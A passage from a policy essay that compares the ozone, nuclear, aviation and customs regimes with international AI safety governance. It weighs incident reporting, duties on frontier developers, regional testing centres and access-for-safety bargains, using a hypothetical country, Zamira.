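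### Five tests for a comparison with AI

These regimes had some advantages that negotiators on AI may not have:

| | Quantity to measure | Known substitute | Physical chokepoint | Stable standard | Why leading states pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Tonnes of each chemical | Yes | A few chemical makers | Mostly | Their own people's health |
| Nuclear | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | For some uses | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Yes | Fewer nuclear-armed states |
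| Aviation | Audit answers and accidents | Not needed | Aircraft and airports | Changes slowly | Their own citizens fly abroad |
| Customs | Measures in place and hours at the border | Not needed | Ports and border posts | Yes | Cheaper exports |
| AI | Computing power, but no agreed measure of risk | For some uses | Advanced chips, until a model's release | No | A weaker and less direct interest |

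#### Is there anything to measure?

A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage to the ozone layer wherever someone releases it, so one number can describe a country's duty. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power used to train a model, which regulators can check against records of chips and electricity. But computing power is an input to training and doesn't measure the harm a model may cause. A later model may have the same dangerous ability after training with much less computing power.

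ICAO avoids part of this problem by measuring how well governments supervise aviation. AI auditors could do the same by asking whether a country has someone who can test a health chatbot in its main languages, whether hospitals know where to report a dangerous answer, and whether anyone has the power to stop sales. A country that builds no models could score well on all of these, just as one that builds no aircraft can do well in an ICAO audit. A high score would show that the country could respond if an ordinary product was unsafe, but it would not prove that a frontier model was safe.

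#### Is there a safer substitute?

The fridge factory could switch to another gas and keep making fridges. Many AI users can make a similar change. If a clinic's chatbot gives unsafe advice in Hausa, the clinic can choose another model or add a guard model. An accountant could work out the extra cost much as the ozone fund does.

The most dangerous AI abilities have no such substitute. A model that finds flaws in software can help repair a hospital's systems or break into them, and removing that ability would end both uses. Governments would have to control who uses the model and for what, which takes continuing supervision rather than a single payment for new machines.

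The ozone fund's method also needs a starting point for measuring extra costs. A fridge factory already exists when the treaty requires it to change, but a country with no AI regulator has nothing to convert, so almost the whole cost of a regulator is extra. The national ozone units are a better model for funding AI regulators than the factory grants are. The fund pays for officials to collect data and apply the rules, and doesn't expect them to earn the money back.

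#### Can anyone control the supply?

Advanced chips are a chokepoint at least as narrow as uranium enrichment, since so few companies can make them. Chesterman also counts cloud services, model development and release as chokepoints, because all are concentrated in a few firms and countries. An inspection system for the largest training centres is therefore imaginable. But unlike plutonium, an open-weight model can be copied by anyone once it is released, so inspectors who arrived after that could not contain it by sealing a facility.

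The ozone treaty's trade ban is even harder to reproduce. It put pressure on every country outside the treaty, but any of them could escape it by joining or complying. A country cannot get American controls on chips and models lifted by signing a safety agreement, and the controls can change with the government in Washington. Chesterman points out that the Biden administration adopted controls on the trained parameters of some closed models in January 2025, and that the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. A poor country might accept strict inspections in return for reliable access to chips, but not if the supplier could cut off that access anyway.

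#### Will the standard last long enough?

A third of the International Civil Aviation Organization's members struggle to update their laws and regulations when its standards change, even though aviation standards change slowly. Tests for AI models can be out of date within a year. If governments wrote today's tests into a treaty, many countries would still be passing the laws to adopt them when the tests were already out of date.

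The customs agreement's categories would therefore suit some AI duties much better than others. A country could reasonably promise to name a responsible regulator now, to collect incident reports in three years, and to test AI health systems in local languages once it had received trained staff. Those duties will still make sense in ten years, but the content of the tests needs a quicker procedure for updates. The ozone treaty has one that might help. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the timetable for a chemical the treaty already covers. That majority must include most of the developed countries and most of the developing ones, and the change then binds every member without a new treaty.

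Long delays also carry more risk for AI than they did for ozone. The ten-year delay on ozone was tolerable because poor countries used few of the chemicals. A ten-year delay in checking medical chatbots would leave patients in those countries unprotected, and a delay for developers of frontier models could attract companies that wanted to avoid testing. Extra time makes sense for a ministry in Malawi or the 15-person company in Hanoi, but not for a large developer that registers in either country.

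#### Would the leading states pay?

Rich countries paid for ozone protection largely out of self-interest. Americans and Europeans would have had more skin cancer if China and India had filled their new fridges with CFCs, and Western chemical companies expected to sell the replacements. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until countries with about two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled had joined. Under an equivalent rule, an AI treaty could not take effect without the United States and probably China.

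Most of the danger AI poses to rich countries comes from models that their own companies or Chinese ones develop. Helping Malawi to regulate chatbots would do a lot for Malawians but would hardly reduce that danger, so Malawi has much less to bargain with than India had in 1990. Rich countries have a stronger self-interested reason to pay for cybersecurity, because criminals can use badly protected computers in one country to attack another. They also have a fairly strong reason to pay for help to large middle-income countries that could host frontier developers or release powerful open models of their own.

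Aviation suggests another reason for rich countries to pay. They want foreign regulators to be competent because their own citizens fly on foreign airlines. As more companies rely on AI services from abroad, rich countries may want the same from foreign AI regulators. But that interest is still too weak to support a budget. Few American patients today, for example, depend on software that a Kenyan regulator has approved.

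Governments without a clear interest in paying may do little until something goes badly wrong. Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions require a crisis, and that governments discussing AI at the UN in 2024 had "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new body. The incidents of 2026 made governments more interested in such a body but have not yet brought in much money.

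## Which arrangements could join common safety rules to unequal capacity?

No arrangement now on offer would make AI safer everywhere, suit a poor state's budget and satisfy both the United States and China. Common incident reports and shared testing centres would help small regulators soonest. Strict duties on the developers of frontier models would do more to reduce the most serious dangers, but they depend on the United States and China, where nearly all those developers work.

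Governments, researchers and campaigners have put forward five main ideas, and a country could adopt several of them at once:

| Arrangement | Does it reduce the risk? | Can a poor state carry it out? | Does that state get a say? | Who pays? | Would the US and China accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common terms and incident reports | A little, by spreading warnings | Yes | Yes, if all countries help to draft them | Each government, but not much | Probably, if voluntary |
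| Strict duties on frontier developers | Yes, for the gravest dangers | Yes, since it has little to do | Not automatically | Developers | Perhaps the tests, but not outside enforcement |
| Duties that start when capacity arrives | Slowly | Yes, by design | Yes, over the timetable | Mostly donors | Probably, if aid stays voluntary |
| Regional testing centres | Yes, for everyday products | Yes, with outside money | Yes, as a co-owner | Members, donors and companies | The centres, yes, but perhaps not their certificates |
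| Access in return for safety | It depends on the conditions | Only with help | Only if it helps to write the terms | Supplier countries and companies | Mainly for partners they choose |

A hypothetical country, Zamira, can illustrate how these arrangements would work in practice. It has nine million people, an AI regulator with six staff and no testing laboratory. Its medicines agency and central bank are small but work well. A foreign company sells a health chatbot there, built on another company's frontier model. When the developer updates the model, the chatbot starts telling parents who write in Zamiran to give small children an adult dose of a malaria medicine. Thirty children fall ill before a hospital notices the pattern.

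### Common terms and incident reports

At the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, Costa Rica proposed "minimal viable interoperability", the smallest set of common practices that would let countries use each other's evidence. Costa Rica's representative wanted progress before the next Dialogue, in May 2027, on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages, according to the United Nations transcript. Countries would also start work on recognising each other's tests, audits and certificates. They would keep their own laws, as the South Centre also wants. Chatham House thinks governments could agree on these steps even while geopolitical tension rises, because the steps are technical and not openly political.

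An adviser to the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates told the same meeting that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk AI". Infosys had tried to use AI to match different countries' rules and found that the same word could stand for different duties. Its speaker said that transparency in ISO's standards means being able to explain a model, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. Someone has to compare the rules duty by duty, because a shared glossary would not solve this. Japan has begun making such comparisons with Southeast Asian countries, and its representative said they had found far more similarities than gaps between the G7's Hiroshima framework and the region's own.

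Rules on incident reporting are still incomplete. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. These contain 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents. Only six set a definite deadline, and 19 state no consequence for failing to report. None requires anyone to combine reports from different companies, so no one is responsible for noticing when several models have the same fault.

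Under Costa Rica's proposal, Zamira would adopt a common form and name an office to receive it. When the children fall ill, a doctor would record the chatbot's name, the model version, the language and the harm. A regulator in a neighbouring country would find a matching report and warn its own hospitals. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued in Geneva that incident reports should also include the people AI has harmed, so that governments can later offer them a remedy. A parent might also notice the wrong dose before a doctor does.

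A common form does not take a dangerous chatbot off the market, as critics can fairly object. An EU official in Geneva wanted governments to go further, arguing that AI needs basic rules that apply everywhere, just as the same safety rules apply to a plane in Kabul and one in New York. But governments can hardly agree on limits before they can compare evidence, and common forms cost little and commit nobody to a foreign law. The greater danger is that terms vague enough for 190 governments to accept will be too vague for testers to use. Five months should be enough for a form and a glossary, but comparable risk categories will probably take longer.

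### Strict duties for a few developers

The China-based World Internet Conference published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), with co-leaders from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge. The report would make leading developers responsible for assessing and managing the risks of frontier models, while each country's duties would depend on its level of development. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), campaigners from the Forum and the Global South Alliance ask for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from older environmental treaties.

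*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty on frontier models. It cites tests that American and British institutes have run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that public bodies can audit such companies.

Governments would first have to decide which models the common rules cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the developer can argue otherwise. South Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶, and a model must also be among the most advanced and meet a severity test, as Schwab and colleagues explain. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would therefore fall under the strict rules in the EU but not in South Korea.

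Zamira would have to do little more than name a contact. It would gain some protection against threats such as a model that could break into its hospitals' records. But this arrangement would do much less for the thirty children. Tests of frontier models concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on whether a model gives the right dose of a malaria medicine in Zamiran. The company that sells the chatbot is not a frontier developer, so the strict duties would not apply to it unless another rule required it to test the finished product.

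Zamira would also struggle to enforce anything against a developer with no office there. Kenya and Nigeria face the same problem, although Schwab and colleagues count the two countries' draft duties on providers among the most demanding in the 20 jurisdictions. Outside EU law and South Korea's AI act, almost no rules in force in those jurisdictions bind developers before they release a model.

Zamira may still benefit from rules made elsewhere, but experts disagree about how much. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a developer can sell one model everywhere and supply its fullest safety documents only in Europe. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a less safe version for other markets would cost too much. If they are right, Zamira gets some protection for free but has no say in the rules.

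#### Would lighter duties create safe havens?

If poor countries have lighter duties, a careless developer could move to one of them. The World Internet Conference report, which supports different duties for different countries, also warns that a gap in one country's rules could endanger the whole world. It calls this the "barrel effect", since a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest plank allows.

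The best reply is to apply the strict duties to the model and its developer, wherever they are, and to give lighter duties only to states and ordinary users. A developer that wanted to sell its model in countries that enforce the rules would then gain nothing by registering in Zamira, though one that wanted the model only for its own use might.

The need for hardware also limits where a developer could hide from the rules. Suppose Zamira has a national pool of 500 advanced chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. A developer that secretly took over the whole pool would need more than six years to reach South Korea's threshold, but less than eight months to reach the EU's. A 100 MW data centre, the size of the first phase planned at Olkaria in Kenya, could hold about 50,000 such chips and pass the Korean threshold in just over three weeks. Middle-income countries with large data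 centres are therefore much more plausible havens than the poorest countries.

Every country, however poor, should therefore be required, at a minimum, to refuse to host training above the threshold unless the developer follows the common rules. Even Zamira could manage this, because a large data centre needs a grid connection and is hard to hide. But the threshold would miss dangerous models that need less computing power and open-weight models that people alter on smaller machines, so governments would have to keep revising it and also test directly what models can do.

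American and Chinese practice may overlap enough to begin work on common safety rules. At a discussion of a possible Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, hosted by the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, researchers presented a comparison of eight jurisdictions, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa. They found convergence on several subjects, including how to measure frontier models and evaluate them before release, according to the Geneva office of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. But governments that favour similar tests at home can still refuse to let others check the results, and the United States has rejected global governance of AI outright.

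### Duties that start when capacity arrives

Costa Rica also wants countries to take on their duties in an order that suits their institutions. If Zamira used the three categories of the customs agreement, it might start collecting incident reports in 2029 and testing health chatbots once it had trained staff.

Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong doses in 2028, leaving children ill. Zamira has still broken no rule, because its duties to collect reports and test chatbots have not yet started.

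Common safety rules could suit countries with unequal capacity if they delayed the state's duties but not the seller's. Zamira could require a foreign company to test its chatbot in Zamiran from the first day. The country's six officials could not repeat every test, but they could refuse any health product that came without a test report. For a small local company, the state or a donor could pay for the test.

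Zamira does not have to wait for an AI law either. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 bodies that help govern AI, and about four in five existed before they took on that role. They found that older regulators can act quickly because companies already answer to them. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, and chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. Zamira's medicines agency could tell clinics and pharmacies not to recommend a health chatbot that has not been tested in Zamiran.

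This shortcut has limits, because an existing duty usually covers only the problem it was written for. A company that must report stolen data may have no duty to report bad advice, and a medicines agency may control drugs but not what a chatbot tells people about them. The Emirati adviser in Geneva gave a similar warning about her own country's experience. A state may supervise AI strictly in banking and not at all in another risky field, because no regulator was already responsible for that field.

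Another objection is that the wait may never end. Donors can fail to pay, and a government that dislikes a duty can keep saying it is not ready. Independent reviewers could decide when a country has the capacity, since governments' own reports on customs reform proved unreliable. A duty could also start on a fixed date unless the reviewers found that the promised help had not come.

The World Internet Conference report suggests debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets, which would give Zamira's finance ministry a reason to care about AI testing. Debt relief works only if creditors agree. The United States and China would probably accept phased obligations more easily than compulsory payments.

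### A testing centre for several countries

Pakistan's delegate said in Geneva that "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess." He wanted countries to treat the ability to evaluate AI as part of safety, and to build it through shared tools, pooled expertise and regional cooperation. The World Internet Conference report similarly proposes shared testing platforms, and also proposes that the major economies be the first to recognise each other's test results for high-risk uses.

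Zamira and seven neighbours could set up one centre with 30 staff. At $50,000 per person, including equipment, it would cost $1.5 million a year, or just under $190,000 for each country. Zamira would send two of the staff and pay native speakers to grade answers when needed. It would also have to pass a law letting its regulator rely on the centre's findings.

A company would submit its chatbot once. The centre would test security, record-keeping and general medical accuracy for all eight countries, then run a separate test in each language. Zamira would accept the common results automatically but could refuse the chatbot if it failed the Zamiran language test.

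The centre could also run trials before a full launch. The UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill suggested linking countries' regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Three clinics in Zamira and three across the border could use the chatbot for a month while nurses checked every answer about medicines.

In the malaria case, the chatbot might have passed the original test, because the fault came with a later update. The certificate should cover only a named version, and the company should have to tell the centre about each important change. A member of the UN's scientific panel, from Australia's research agency CSIRO, said in Geneva that evidence from real use can reveal more than benchmark scores. With the hospital's report, the centre could reproduce the fault and warn all eight countries, perhaps on the same day.

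But only Zamira's own authorities could order the company to withdraw the chatbot. Many countries have neglected to connect testing with the power to act on the results. Of the 31 AI-specific bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified, only four have enforcement powers, and one of those is still a proposal in a Kenyan bill.

Under mutual recognition, one careless tester can let an unsafe product into every member's market. One shared centre is safer in this respect than eight national laboratories that have to accept each other's certificates, because companies can't choose the most lenient one. Members could pay outsiders to repeat a sample of the centre's tests each year, and limit the share of its budget that comes from company fees.

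The United States and China have little reason to oppose such a centre, but it is unclear whether they or the EU would accept its certificates. Local developers would at first gain a regional market but not a global one. The centre would also need developers' permission to look inside closed models, and eight small countries may be too small a market to insist on it. They could still catch the wrong dose by testing the answers that their own people receive.

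### Access in return for safety

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), citing a 2024 study by Klein and Patrick, treats the nuclear treaty's exchange of inspections for help as a model for AI. It proposes an international body that would set negotiated safety standards, check compliance through features built into AI chips, and send auditors if anyone disputed the result. The checks would run locally, so a country could prove what its chips had done without revealing private data.

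*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a narrower club, in which allies led by the United States would train a model together on well-protected computers. Members could use the model online, and licensed organisations in each country could adapt it for local services. The paper supports sharing benefits beyond the club partly because misuse of AI in the global South could threaten rich countries too.

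A country might also receive computing power instead of a model. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres with an explicit duty to serve developing countries. Development banks and donors would share the cost of access for poorer countries. Published rules would give priority to projects in the public interest, and independent reviewers would help keep the selection fair. The two campaign networks also want global public investment in compute, but the summary of their statement does not make that investment conditional on meeting safety rules.

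An agreement might require Zamira to pass a safety law, protect its accounts from thieves and accept audits. In return, its hospitals could use a frontier model at a fixed price and its university could get computing time. When the children fell ill, the agreement could require the developer to restore the earlier version within a day and help find the fault.

But the supplier's government could also blame Zamira's health ministry for careless supervision and cut off every service that used the model. Ministers who feared this would have a reason to hide accidents, so the agreement would have to protect honest reports. It should also leave suspensions to a panel where countries like Zamira could vote, and require notice before any suspension except in an emergency.

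Pakistan and others could call this gatekeeping under a treaty, because a few suppliers would decide what poor countries had to do to get access. But suppliers and their governments already have this power, as the withdrawals of June 2026 showed. A treaty that poorer countries helped write could limit that power.

Another weakness of the bargain is that Zamira can already download a capable Chinese model without promising anything. It would accept audits only if the restricted model were much better or the offer included chips and electricity. The bargain also could not safely include a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can take them back once they are shared.

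The United States and China are both more likely to offer access to partners they choose than to provide it through a body they do not control. Zamira could then receive two offers with different safety conditions, and there would no longer be a common standard.

### Could one agreement combine them?

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, propose a single Global AI Governance Roadmap. They work at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, and Norway helped to fund their paper. The Roadmap would cover the risks of AI, the distribution of its benefits and the compatibility of national rules, with six annexes:

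- a common framework for testing frontier models and disclosing the results
- a declaration on information integrity, including the labelling of synthetic media and the protection of elections
- a plan for access to computing, data and skills, with a voluntary trust fund
- minimum standards for governments' own use of AI, which would also cover their contractors
- a minimum set of documents for AI systems, with templates for agreements on mutual recognition
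- a paper on how to coordinate the many bodies that work on AI

One proposal is a 24-month process. Governments would spend six months agreeing on the scope, a year gathering evidence and preparing the annexes, and six months negotiating a text for the General Assembly.

A package would let Zamira accept common documents and incident reports in return for testers and computing time, while richer countries would pay partly because they want a common framework for frontier models. But the trust fund would be voluntary, so Zamira could take on new duties and again receive less than it expected. A stronger version would follow the customs agreement and start the costly duties only when the money arrived.

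Packages are also slow, since a dispute over elections or synthetic media could delay a simple incident form. Governments could avoid this by adopting each annex when it is ready, but they would lose some of the chance to trade concessions across annexes. Camelli and de Mooij expect resistance from supporters of existing efforts, such as the G7's Hiroshima Process, who may see a UN process as a competitor. They answer that the Roadmap would connect those efforts and leave technical standards to bodies such as ISO and ITU.

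The Dialogue is not yet able to do this work. The General Assembly set it up for discussion, not negotiation, and gave it no new money from the UN's regular budget. Governments would probably have to use the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact to change the Dialogue's mandate. The co-chairs of the May session are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas. De Mooij warns in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the inclusiveness that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes it hard for countries to agree on more than the minimum they will all accept.

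Child safety may be the easiest place to begin, and the Geneva co-chairs singled it out in their summary. Tanner and colleagues report that the G7 countries also made commitments on it in the summer of 2026, including coordinated action against AI-generated sexual abuse material. France, the host, involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions. A common form for reporting AI harm to children would be a modest first test of whether rich and poor countries can share evidence, and a doctor in Zamira could use the form without waiting for a laboratory.
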